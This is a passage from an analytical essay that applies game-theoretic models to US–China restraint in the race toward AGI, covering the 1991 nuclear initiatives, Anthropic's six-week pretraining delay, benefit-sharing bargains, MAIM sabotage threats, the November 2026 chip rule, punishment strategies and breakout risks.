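Reciprocal steps worked much better in 1991. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy many of its short-range nuclear weapons and take its bombers off alert. Mikhail Gorbachev announced comparable Soviet measures eight days later. Bush went further on 28 January 1992, and Yeltsin responded the next day. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) calls the measures "unilateral-reciprocal", because the United States acted on its own while challenging Moscow to take similar steps. The American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, its largest reduction over so short a period.

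Bush did not negotiate any of this beforehand. Soviet leaders heard of the plan only hours before his speech. According to Koch, only the proposals for talks and for the treaty that became START II required Soviet agreement. The previous treaty, START I, had taken nine years to negotiate.

The United States also gave up little by moving first. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so American short-range missiles in Germany could mostly reach countries that were no longer enemies. After the failed coup in Moscow that August, American officials worried that the Soviet government might lose control of its warheads and wanted it to gather them in. Bush therefore had good reasons to make the cuts even if Gorbachev did nothing, and both sides kept thousands of long-range weapons in case the other cheated.

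A government deciding whether to slow down AGI can't count on such an easy first move, but it can copy the method. It can start with measures it would not regret taking alone, such as better security for its laboratories, and announce them in a form that its rival can match. It should also provide for inspections, which the initiatives did not. American officials later accused Russia of not completing its share of the cuts.

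### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company wanted the delay of at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems.

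Amodei considered a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. However, the AI Futures Project calculates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher, but Anthropic still loses far less than six weeks of progress because research continues while the training run is delayed.

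Anthropic's other new rule may matter more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that this policy would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait, the shortest Amodei wants the law to require at first, would delay it by 126 days. The delays are short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only a little worse. In his earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hoped that slowing down might give an extra year or two.

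If these estimates are roughly right, a leader can give up much of its nominal lead while losing little of its actual advantage. That makes the first step safe. It also means that the delay alone hardly slows the race, and that rivals learn little from it about what the leader would do if restraint meant a larger loss. The benefit comes mostly from how the company uses the time, for instance to improve security, since theft could quickly erase its lead.

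Rivals may be unable to tell whether the delay happened. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. It still holds that something moved, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), which posted the announcement on LessWrong, asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage of its normal cycle.

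### Why a company is not a state

When one company slows down, its competitors in the same country do not have to. China would still face OpenAI, Google and other American companies, so Anthropic's delay does not amount to American restraint. Favaro and Clark similarly write that a pause by one laboratory would change which laboratory leads but achieve little else.

A government could make all its laboratories slow down together, and its courts could enforce an assurance contract between them. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. But governments have been less willing than companies. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's first essay, while Trump and Beijing rejected it.

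A company that falls behind loses customers, investors and staff, but a state might lose its security. But a leading state may have more time to spare than a leading company. Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, compared with a few months between American companies.

Some of that lead might survive a slowdown, because when the leader slows down, the follower has less to copy and slows down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models, for example by training its own models on their output. The article concludes that limiting American companies' computing power or their use of AI in research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. In the running example, if a lone restrainer kept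 a 40% chance of being first instead of 30%, the gain from racing would fall from 12 to 6 and the threshold from 60% to 30%.

Lifland proposes that the United States use its lead to pause AI research as soon as possible, to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. Being able to resume limits the loss, as it does with small steps. But a rival with no interest in a deal could keep talking until the lead was gone, so the government would need to decide in advance how much of its lead it would give up. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has, so a pause of this kind could only open the way to an agreement.

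China can't take the same first step, because it has no lead to give up. It would have to start with a different sacrifice, such as admitting a serious accident or letting foreign inspectors into a data centre.

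## Changing the payoffs with shared benefits, penalties and threats

Inspections and small steps help a government cope with the existing payoffs, but it can also try to change them by rewarding restraint, penalising a racer or threatening to wreck the racer's project. A measure lowers the confidence threshold k only if it reduces P − S, the loss from holding back while the rival races, or increases R − T, the loss from racing against a careful rival.

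### Three measures compared

The table applies three measures to the running example, where the threshold starts at 60%. The last column repeats the calculation for states that expect a shared harm of only 10 and so start in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Measure | R | T | P | S | Threshold k | k if the shared harm is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 62 | 50 | 38 | 60% | None (Prisoner's Dilemma) |
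| The first state to reach AGI gives 10 to the second | 70 | 58 | 50 | 42 | 40% | 80% |
| A lone racer expects a penalty of 7 | 70 | 55 | 50 | 38 | 44% | 71% |
| A lone restrainer receives insurance of 6 | 70 | 62 | 50 | 44 | 43% | None (Prisoner's Dilemma) |
| All three together | 70 | 51 | 50 | 48 | 10% | 18% |

If the winner gives the loser 10 units of benefit, first place is worth 90 instead of 100 and second place is worth 50 instead of 40. R and P stay the same, because two states with even odds are as likely to give as to receive. T falls because a lone racer usually wins and has to give up the units, and S rises because a lone restrainer usually loses and receives them. Each unit transferred lowers k by two percentage points. At 30 units, the two places are worth the same and neither state gains by racing.

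A penalty by itself lowers only T. An expected penalty of 7 could be a 70% chance of losing 10 or a 50% chance of losing 14. The racer bears most of the harm, but sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them. If enforcement lowers the restrained state's payoff by 3, k is 50% instead of 44%, and if it lowers it by 10.5, k returns to 60%. A government that has just fallen behind may also prefer making a deal with the likely winner to punishing it.

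A penalty that falls only on the first state to deploy can deter even a state that thinks the race has already begun. Warnings about shared danger do not deter such a state, as Tan argues in *The Suicide Region*. With the numbers used earlier for Tan's model, a penalty of 7 would raise the prize needed to make deploying first worthwhile from 12.5 to 21.25.

Insurance raises only S, so it helps a state that fears being exploited but doesn't deter one that wants to exploit its rival. Allies or other worried countries would have to pay for it, and payment would fall due when the racing state was close to AGI and those countries had the most reason to stay on good terms with that state.

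The rivals could do without outside insurers if each deposited 6 with a neutral country. A state that raced alone would forfeit its deposit to the other; otherwise, both would get their money back. T would then be 56 and S 44, giving a threshold of 30%. The neutral country would need to be able to tell who had raced, and it would hold a very large sum, since 6 is 6% of the value of being first to AGI.

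In the earlier illustration, Washington put the chance of Chinese restraint at 25%, or at 47% after successful reassurance. Any one of the measures in the table would make restraint worthwhile for Washington at 47%, but at 25% it would need the combination.

A government can also insure itself against coming second, which doesn't require a promise from anyone. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. They don't present this as a way to win or slow the race. But if such preparations made second place worth 50 without changing the value of first place, k would fall from 60% to 50%.

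The effect depends on what the preparations protect against. If they made a country safer from a runaway AGI, they would reduce the shared harm c, and with c at 15 the threshold would rise to 80%. Countries would still have good reason to prepare, since a catastrophe would do less harm, but joint restraint would be harder to reach.

### Would the winner pay?

The 40% threshold for benefit sharing assumes that every winner shares its benefits, including one that cheated. The result depends heavily on who shares and who receives.

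| Who pays 10 after winning | Who receives it after losing | Threshold k |
|---|---|---|
| Any state | Only a state that held back | 25% |
| Any state | Any state | 40% |
| Only a state that held back | Only a state that held back | 60% |
| Only a state that held back | Any state | 75% |

A sharing agreement adds nothing if the only winners that share are those that kept their promise to hold back, and it makes racing more attractive if they also share with states that broke the promise. The agreement lowers the threshold only if it also binds a state that broke its promise and now has AGI. No court could force such a state to share, and if AGI brings the advantage that many people expect, no rival could either.

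Even a partial belief that the winner will pay helps somewhat. Under the simplest rule, in which any winner should pay any loser, a state that sees a 50% chance of payment has a threshold of 50%. But the governments that most fear domination by the winner are also the least likely to believe the winner will pay.

### Older technology in return for restraint

States could share benefits continually, before anyone has won. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which a leading state shares some of its technology and a lagging state gives up the race. The IAEA itself helps countries with civilian nuclear power and inspects their plants. The paper is a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI and apparently has not appeared in a journal.

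In the model, two states accumulate discoveries, and one starts ahead. In each period, a state can do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. The research may produce a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery at the frontier could be transformative AI, and neither state knows in advance which one will be. Transformative AI ends the race, giving the winner a lasting benefit and the other state a lasting loss. Until the race ends, every discovery yields a benefit in each period. The leader gets the whole benefit while only it has the discovery, and the two states split the benefit once both have it.

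The bargain works as follows.

1. The laggard does no research.
2. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same.
3. If the leader fails to share or the laggard resumes research, the bargain ends for good and both are free to race.
4. If the leader reaches transformative AI, it keeps that discovery.

The leader is then certain to finish first. The laggard gets a growing supply of tested technology without paying for research or repeating the leader's mistakes. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

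The leader is always tempted to stop sharing. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, each discovery yields 0.9 per period, and a leader that keeps one to itself earns an extra 0.45 in every later period. Only the threat that the laggard will rejoin the race deters the leader, and the strength of that threat depends on the gap between them.

| Discoveries between leader and laggard | Laggard | Leader | Result |
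|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Races, because it might overtake | Would share | Race |
| 2 | Accepts the bargain | Shares | Bargain holds |
| 3 or more | Would accept the bargain | Stops sharing, because it has little to fear | Race |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears only when the everyday benefits of AI are moderate. When the benefits are small, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up on its own or accepts a bargain the leader offers to prevent accidents. When they are too large, the temptation to defect is too strong, however wide or narrow the gap between the two.

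High stakes can make the bargain easier. In the example, the loser loses 4 per period once the race ends. If it lost only 1, the bargain would fail whatever the gap between leader and laggard, because the leader would not fear defeat enough to share. In the RAND model, by contrast, a bigger difference between first and second place raises the threshold. The models differ because a laggard that is far enough behind in Stafford and Trager's example will accept the bargain anyway, so only the leader needs a reason to cooperate.

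Cash would often be a worse inducement than technology. If the leader pays the laggard not to do research, the gap between them widens until the leader is far enough ahead to stop paying. The laggard expects this, so it resumes research shortly before the payments would end. The leader expects that in turn and stops paying slightly earlier, and the same reasoning repeats until the deal fails from the start. Sharing technology avoids this by keeping the laggard close enough to remain a threat, which gives the leader a reason to keep cooperating. It works better than cash when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off.

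Stafford and Trager also tested whether the bargain holds when monitoring is weak. When the laggard can do research in secret, it may still choose not to, because research is expensive, an accident would reveal the work, and the leader keeps sharing technology anyway. When the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share on a fixed schedule. But an unlucky leader may run out of things to share, and the laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating. The bargain can still hold in both cases under some assumptions, though the leader may well refuse it if the laggard has a good chance of getting ahead in secret.

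Unlike joint restraint, this bargain lets the leader keep going while the laggard accepts that it will come second. Beijing might regard that as surrender. The bargain also reduces the danger without removing it, since the leader's own research can still go wrong. Stafford and Trager leave investment in safety out of the model, although they expect a leader without a competitor to feel less pressure to cut corners. They think a complete ban on the most dangerous technologies might be better for humanity.

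Nobody knows whether the American lead, which Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months, is the right size for such a deal. The model measures the gap in discoveries, which can't be converted into months in any obvious way. If AI systems speed up AI research, the number of discoveries in a six-month lead could grow quickly, and an American government that felt secure would have less reason to share.

### What the nuclear bargain achieved

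Stafford and Trager use the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as their historical case. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Many countries without the bomb objected that this would divide the world permanently into haves and have-nots. The superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967, and the final version promised the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses.

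In 1958, American intelligence listed several of the objectors among the countries that could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers wanted their signatures because they were close to having a bomb, but they were still far enough away that civilian technology seemed a reasonable trade. Around 40 countries have had the ability to build nuclear weapons, and only nine have them.

Scholars disagree about how much of this the bargain explains. The historian Dane Swango argues that the United States was not committed to helping the states that signed, and that it also helped some that didn't. Alliances that promised American protection gave many governments another reason to go without a bomb. Some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. *Security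 Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*, an article in the journal *Orbis*, notes a continuing debate about whether the whole arrangement has done more harm than good.

The harmful side of the trade would be worse with AI. A nuclear power reactor is at least a different object from a bomb, but last year's general-purpose model may be a large part of what a state needs to build next year's. If an older system could do useful AI research, giving it to the lagging state might help that state cheat.

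Safety methods would be less risky to share. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety and security even during the Cold War. But the record is mixed, and complex technologies proved harder to share than simple ones. Methods for controlling advanced AI are likely to be complex, and some would also make the recipient's systems more useful.

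### Threatening to disable a project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on threats instead of shared benefits. It proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They could first covertly degrade training runs and, if that failed, physically attack data centres. No state makes such a bid because each knows its rivals would respond this way.

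Hendrycks and colleagues consider this the default situation between AI powers, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. They want states to make the threats clear and allow enough transparency that nobody attacks by mistake, but they do not call for attacks. They have little faith in a moratorium, which they think would lack effective enforcement.

MAIM would change both T and S. Suppose that successful sabotage in the running example leaves the two states level, with 50 each, as in a joint race. If sabotage always worked, a lone racer and a lone restrainer would both get 50, so holding back would carry no extra loss and the threshold would be zero. If it worked half the time, T would be 56, S would be 44, and the threshold would be 30%. A government's willingness to hold back would then depend more on confidence in its spies and saboteurs than on trust in its rival's intentions.

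The main objection is that the threat is not credible. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for RAND. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay by one of the three, argues that neither country could carry out the basic threat without nuclear weapons. It recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

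In the running example, a state that has been left behind expects a payoff of 38 if it does nothing. If it carries out its threat and sabotage is certain to work, it expects 50, unless the attack starts a war, which we score as −100 for both sides. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the chance of war is below 8%. If sabotage works only half the time, the chance must be below about 4%. Few governments would be confident that the risk of war was that low if they bombed a nuclear power's data centres, though they might be if they used a quiet cyberattack.

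A state that expected the winner to subjugate it would think differently. If being left behind were worth −50, sabotage that was certain to succeed would be worthwhile at any chance of war up to 67%. MAIM's credibility therefore depends on how bad it is to come second. The political scientist James Fearon, who contributed a chapter to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, doubts that AGI would overturn nuclear deterrence. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even ASI would struggle to overcome. If so, states would have less reason to race, and one that fell behind would have less reason to risk war over a data centre.

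MAIM also needs targets that a rival can find and reach. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls this kind of arrangement a "Threat of Sabotage" regime, and argues that it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and was able to disrupt it. A project spread across many data centres, or one that advanced mainly through better algorithms, would be hard to monitor or disrupt.

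States would also try to protect their projects from sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are open to carefully designed deterrence as an alternative to racing, but they point out that if states harden their projects against covert sabotage, only the threat of physical attack remains, which is much less stable. The security that Anthropic and other companies are adding to keep out thieves would also keep out saboteurs. Good security helps a careful leader by making theft less likely, but it removes the lowest and safest steps on MAIM's escalation ladder.

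The other danger is that the threat could start a war by mistake. In the case where sabotage works half the time and the threshold is 30%, a 5% chance of a false alarm leading to war between two states that were both holding back would lower R from 70 to 61.5 and raise the threshold to 52%. At 10%, R would fall to 53, less than a lone racer's 56, so the threat meant to protect restraint would have made racing the better choice and put the states in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

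### When sabotage is no longer a threat

Under MAIM, a state that holds back is safe from attack. Without that safety, both states can carry out the sabotage they would only threaten under MAIM, and this is the equilibrium in Root's model.

Root then makes the model more realistic. Adding "wonder weapons", which an AGI breakthrough might produce, increases the incentive to compete. Allowing pre-emptive strikes or repeated play also makes things worse, although repetition often helps players cooperate in other games. Only the accumulating risks to both countries, which play the same role as the shared harm c in the RAND model, may make cooperation possible.

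The running example shows why sabotage of this kind doesn't deter a rival. Suppose it lowers each state's payoff by 7 whatever either state does. The differences between the four payoffs stay the same, so the threshold is still 60%. A threat changes a rival's choice only if the rival can avoid the harm by choosing differently. Deterrence therefore also requires a credible promise not to sabotage a rival that shows restraint.

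The United States and China have made neither the threat nor the promise explicit. If each is already breaking into the other's laboratories for ordinary intelligence, neither could easily show that it would stop in return for the other's restraint.

### The chip rule of November 2026

American chip controls are the closest thing to a penalty already in force. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Existing rules restricted sales of the best chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this a critical loophole.

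Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The limit is the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together towards the limit, and that chips installed earlier can come under the rule if their use changes. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion to China.

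It is not a complete ban, because BIS will consider applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Its legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, and that BIS had supported a bill in Congress to extend its authority.

The rule would not make restraint safer for the United States relative to racing if it raised the American chance of reaching AGI first by ten percentage points in every outcome. The United States would gain 6 whether it raced or held back, and China would lose 6. Both countries' thresholds would stay at 60%, because the rule would change who is ahead but not what either country gains by racing.

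The result changes if the chip shortage mainly hurts China when it sprints, which is plausible because sprinting takes more computing power. Suppose racing adds only 10 percentage points to China's chance of being first, instead of 20. If the United States held back alone, it would get 44 instead of 38, so it would be safer in the ordinary sense. But it would also get 56 instead of 50 from a joint race, so its threshold would stay at 60%. China's threshold would fall to 30% because it would gain less by racing. On these assumptions, the rule helps most by making restraint a better choice for China.

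That helps only if Beijing thinks Washington might hold back too. China's Commerce Ministry responded the next day that the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. The ministry asked for consultation and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the dispute could affect the talks on AI safety.

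Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing thought there was a 40% chance that Washington wanted joint restraint. Suppose it also thought Washington would be 90% likely to issue such a rule if it sought dominance, and 60% likely if it wanted joint restraint. After the rule, Beijing's estimate that Washington wanted joint restraint would fall from 40% to 31%. If Beijing also thought a willing Washington was 75% likely to trust China enough to hold back, its estimate of the chance of American restraint would fall from 30% to 23%. China would still race, but that estimate would be 7 percentage points below its new threshold, compared with 30 points below the old one before the rule.

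So the rule need not convince Beijing that cooperation is off the table, and the summit in Shenzhen suggests that it did not. Three days after BIS issued the rule, Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, told NDTV that Beijing wanted to stop the "spiral" of controls and saw Trump as its best option. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University was less hopeful, saying the summit would not change America's basic decision to compete. Beijing also cannot easily dismiss the rule as the work of a few hawks, because BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed it, and the Treasury's head, Bessent, leads the American side in the talks with China.

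The favourable calculation may not last, because unreliable access to foreign chips gives Chinese companies more reason to buy Chinese ones. Once those are good enough, China again has more to gain from racing, and Washington loses both the penalty and its ability to see how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. Retaliation could do damage sooner, since analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect Beijing to answer further curbs with its own.

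A larger weakness is that China cannot get more chips under the rule by slowing its most dangerous work. As an incentive, the rule resembles sabotage that continues whatever the victim does. American policy has had the same weakness when it was more generous. In January 2026, BIS began to consider sales of chips such as the H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The conditions included sufficient supply in the United States, third-party testing and checks on customers, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), but they did not concern the pace of China's AI development.

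Stafford and Trager count a decision not to restrict exports as one way for a leader to share technology. Selling China the H200 while keeping newer chips back is close to the bargain in their model, and Trump has suggested that the next generation, Blackwell, might follow in two or three years. But Washington has so far offered the older technology without asking for restraint, then tightened access without saying what China would gain by showing restraint. The case-by-case reviews give Washington a way to make access depend on restraint. For example, BIS could approve more computing power for Chinese companies that let inspectors check their largest training runs. It is taking comments on the remote-access rule until 19 January 2027.

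## Keeping an agreement stable over time and with more parties

Rewards and penalties can make joint restraint attractive when two states agree to it, but the states then have to keep the agreement for years while AGI gets closer, governments change and other developers catch up.

### Punishment when the game can end

States that deal with each other repeatedly can respond to what the other did earlier. A state that cheats gains once but then loses its rival's cooperation, so states can sustain cooperation even in a Prisoner's Dilemma if both care enough about the future. This fails if they know which round is the last, because no later round remains in which to punish cheating. Each state then expects the other to cheat in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. The same can happen when states hold back in steps.

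In a Stag Hunt, cooperation does not unravel backward from the last round, because joint restraint is an equilibrium even then. The danger comes from a rival that sees, or might see, the situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Nobody knows in advance when AGI will arrive, but its arrival may end the game. Abraham and colleagues use their repeated model to ask whether punishment can still work. They consider a "grim trigger", in which both states hold back until one of them races, and then both race for good. Let I_R, I_T and I_P be the interim returns per round from joint restraint, racing alone and joint racing. Restraint then holds if

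c + p / (1 − p) × (I_R − I_P) > (1 − p) × g + p × (I_T − I_P).

The left side is what a cheat loses, and the right side is what it gains.

- The shared harm, c, counts in full because one defection starts a permanent race, so AGI will be the risky kind whenever it comes.
- The next term is the income lost because a race pays less per round than joint restraint, multiplied by the average number of rounds before AGI.
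- (1 − p) × g is the chance that AGI arrives in the very round of the cheating, multiplied by the gain from racing. Nobody can punish this part.
- The last term is the extra income a cheat earns in the one round before its rival responds, if AGI has not arrived.

In the earlier example, where p is 0.9 and a lone racer's return is 7, the interim returns produced a Prisoner's Dilemma in which racing alone was worth 125 and joint restraint 115. Under the grim trigger, cheating is worth only about 90, so both states hold back.

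Without the interim returns, the condition simplifies to c > (1 − p) × g. With c at 10, restraint holds unless the chance of AGI in a single round exceeds 83%. With c at 5, the limit is 42%. Abraham and colleagues keep this chance constant, but they accept that it may rise as knowledge accumulates. A state that expects little harm might therefore keep an agreement while AGI is distant and break it when AGI is close. A rival that foresees this has reason to race earlier.

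A round lasts as long as it takes the other state to notice cheating and respond, so more frequent inspections make punishment more effective. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in any given year. A state with c = 5 would cheat if inspectors checked once a year, but it would comply if they checked every six months, because the chance of AGI arriving between checks would fall to 29%.

Under the grim trigger, a single false alarm can also start a permanent race. With p at 0.9 and a 10% chance of a false alarm in each round, the chance of this happening before AGI arrives is 47%. States could agree on a milder response, such as racing for two rounds and then returning to restraint. With c at 10 and no interim returns, this would still deter cheating, which would be worth 68.5, compared with 70 for restraint. But the states could not easily undo what they had learned while racing.

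### Young's consortium

Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, models any number of states and companies that can share what they know. The shared pool becomes more valuable as more developers contribute. Young finds that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under three conditions:

1. Shared knowledge grows fast enough to outweigh each member's fear of the others' progress.
2. Verification is cheap enough for members to accept it.
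3. Punishment costs a cheat more than it gains by working alone.

Behind these conditions is a standard test of patience. If δ is the weight a state gives to the next period relative to this one, cooperation holds when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

When c is 10 in the running example, T is 72, R is 70 and P is 60, so δ must be at least 17%. This is the same as the RAND condition, with p, the chance that the game continues, in place of δ.

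Young assumes that an audit catches 80% of violations, but if inspectors audit only half the members in each period, the chance of catching a violation is 40%. The proof also relies on a theorem about perfect monitoring, and payoffs in the model continue forever, so AGI never ends the game. Both simplifications make cooperation look easier than it would be.

Young's most practical proposal is automatic punishment. Within 72 hours of a verified violation, the consortium would cut off the violator's access to shared models, restrict its computing power and suspend its membership. This would avoid a long political argument over whether to act. But leading members would already have received the latest models in real time, so a violator among them could use those models to race ahead. Young also concedes that a developer might train a small system below the detection limit and then scale it up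 quickly, and that rival blocs or newcomers could undermine the consortium.

### Is breakout too easy?

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the best-known case against relying on an agreement in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He calls hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that governments that understood AGI well enough to fear it would also understand that falling months behind could mean staying behind for good. Each would be tempted to break out (abandon the agreement and race to superintelligence) and would fear that the other might do so first. Aschenbrenner wants democracies to hold a healthy lead and give up part of it when they need time for safety.

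This argument leaves out what governments would also learn about the danger. In the running example, suppose that understanding AGI better doubles both the advantage of being first, from 60 to 120, and the shared harm, from 20 to 40. The confidence threshold stays at 60%. Better understanding makes cooperation harder only if it raises the advantage of being first by a larger proportion than the shared harm.

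The argument about timing is stronger. In the RAND model, a state that discovers cheating can immediately race on even terms, but in reality the cheater would keep its head start. Suppose an agreement holds two equal states 12 months of work short of AGI, and one resumes work. Inspectors take three months to notice, and the other state takes four more to restart. Working at the same speed, the violator reaches AGI in month 12 and its rival in month 19, even though the inspectors gave nine months' warning.

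Racing in response therefore deters cheating only if the cheater's head start leaves it unsure of winning. In the running example, a state does better by breaking out than by joint restraint if breaking out gives it more than an 83% chance of being first. If c is 10, the threshold is 67%. Aschenbrenner is right about states in a Stag Hunt only if breakout makes victory nearly certain, rather than just more likely.

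The evidence from 2026 points to short warning times. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that developers have built a frontier data centre in as little as four months, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site will take 12 months. A violator that already has enough chips and buildings could skip construction. AI is also speeding up its own development, and METR estimated that it had very roughly doubled the speed of development at Anthropic. At twice the speed, the violator in the example would finish in month 6, before its rival had restarted.

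Beijing has more reason to fear a breakout than Washington does, because the United States already leads by about seven months, according to Finke. In the original example, breaking out gives a country a seven-month head start, which would put the United States 14 months ahead but only bring China level. A long agreement would probably narrow the American lead as both countries reached the same limit.

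A seven-month lead is also a weak basis for Aschenbrenner's alternative, because a single delay for safety could use up almost all of it. He suggests that developers might have to delay by six months during an intelligence explosion to make their systems safe.

States could instead try to slow breakout. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if states dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Dismantling them would also end most present uses of AI. Their draft treaty keeps the chips, which they admit might leave too little time to stop a violator.

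One possible middle course is for the United States and China to install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's large chip clusters. Either government could then stop a breakout by the other without having to develop AI faster. But it could also threaten to use its switch in a dispute over trade or Taiwan, which would make both sides reluctant to install them.

### Hunts with more than two hunters

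Abraham and colleagues leave games with more than two players to future work, but adding players raises the same basic difficulty as a contract that five developers must all sign. If each of five other parties is independently 90% likely to comply, the chance that all five comply is again 59%, just below the 60% threshold in the running example.

| Other parties that must comply | Chance that all comply if each is 90% likely to | Reliability each needs for a 60% chance |
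|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% |
| 2 | 81% | 77% |
| 5 | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 95% |

The parties' decisions would not really be independent. After a frightening accident, all of them might hold back, and the chance that all five comply could then be close to 90%. Fear can also spread among them, since one state's decision to race gives the others a reason to race too.

An agreement is much more likely to succeed if it can survive a violation. If any four of the five members could contain a violation by the fifth, the chance of success would rise from 59% to 92%. Negotiators therefore need to know which parties could make the agreement fail on their own.

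Scher and colleagues think an agreement needs both the United States and China. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. The two countries could therefore sustain a pause by themselves for a while, but to keep it going they would need to recruit or restrain others.

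Nuclear arms control shows how a third country can unsettle an agreement between two. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Russia's war in Ukraine was one obstacle to extending it. Another, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), was American concern about China's growing arsenal. Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute, doubts that the treaties of the superpower era can work among three nuclear "peers", but thinks that AI's role in nuclear weapons may offer more room for cooperation.

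A small coalition that controlled the supply of chips might be able to hold everyone else back, but it would need Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles and allows IAEA inspections. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. The coalition would also need China, because Aschenbrenner judged in 2024 that the chips China could already make were good enough for AGI, even if they gave less performance for the money.

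Controls on new chips would not cover the chips countries already have. Scher and colleagues want the coalition to find those too, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

Better algorithms would weaken the coalition further, just as they would weaken inspections. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips would need about 400 five years later. A single invention can also bring a sudden jump in efficiency. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

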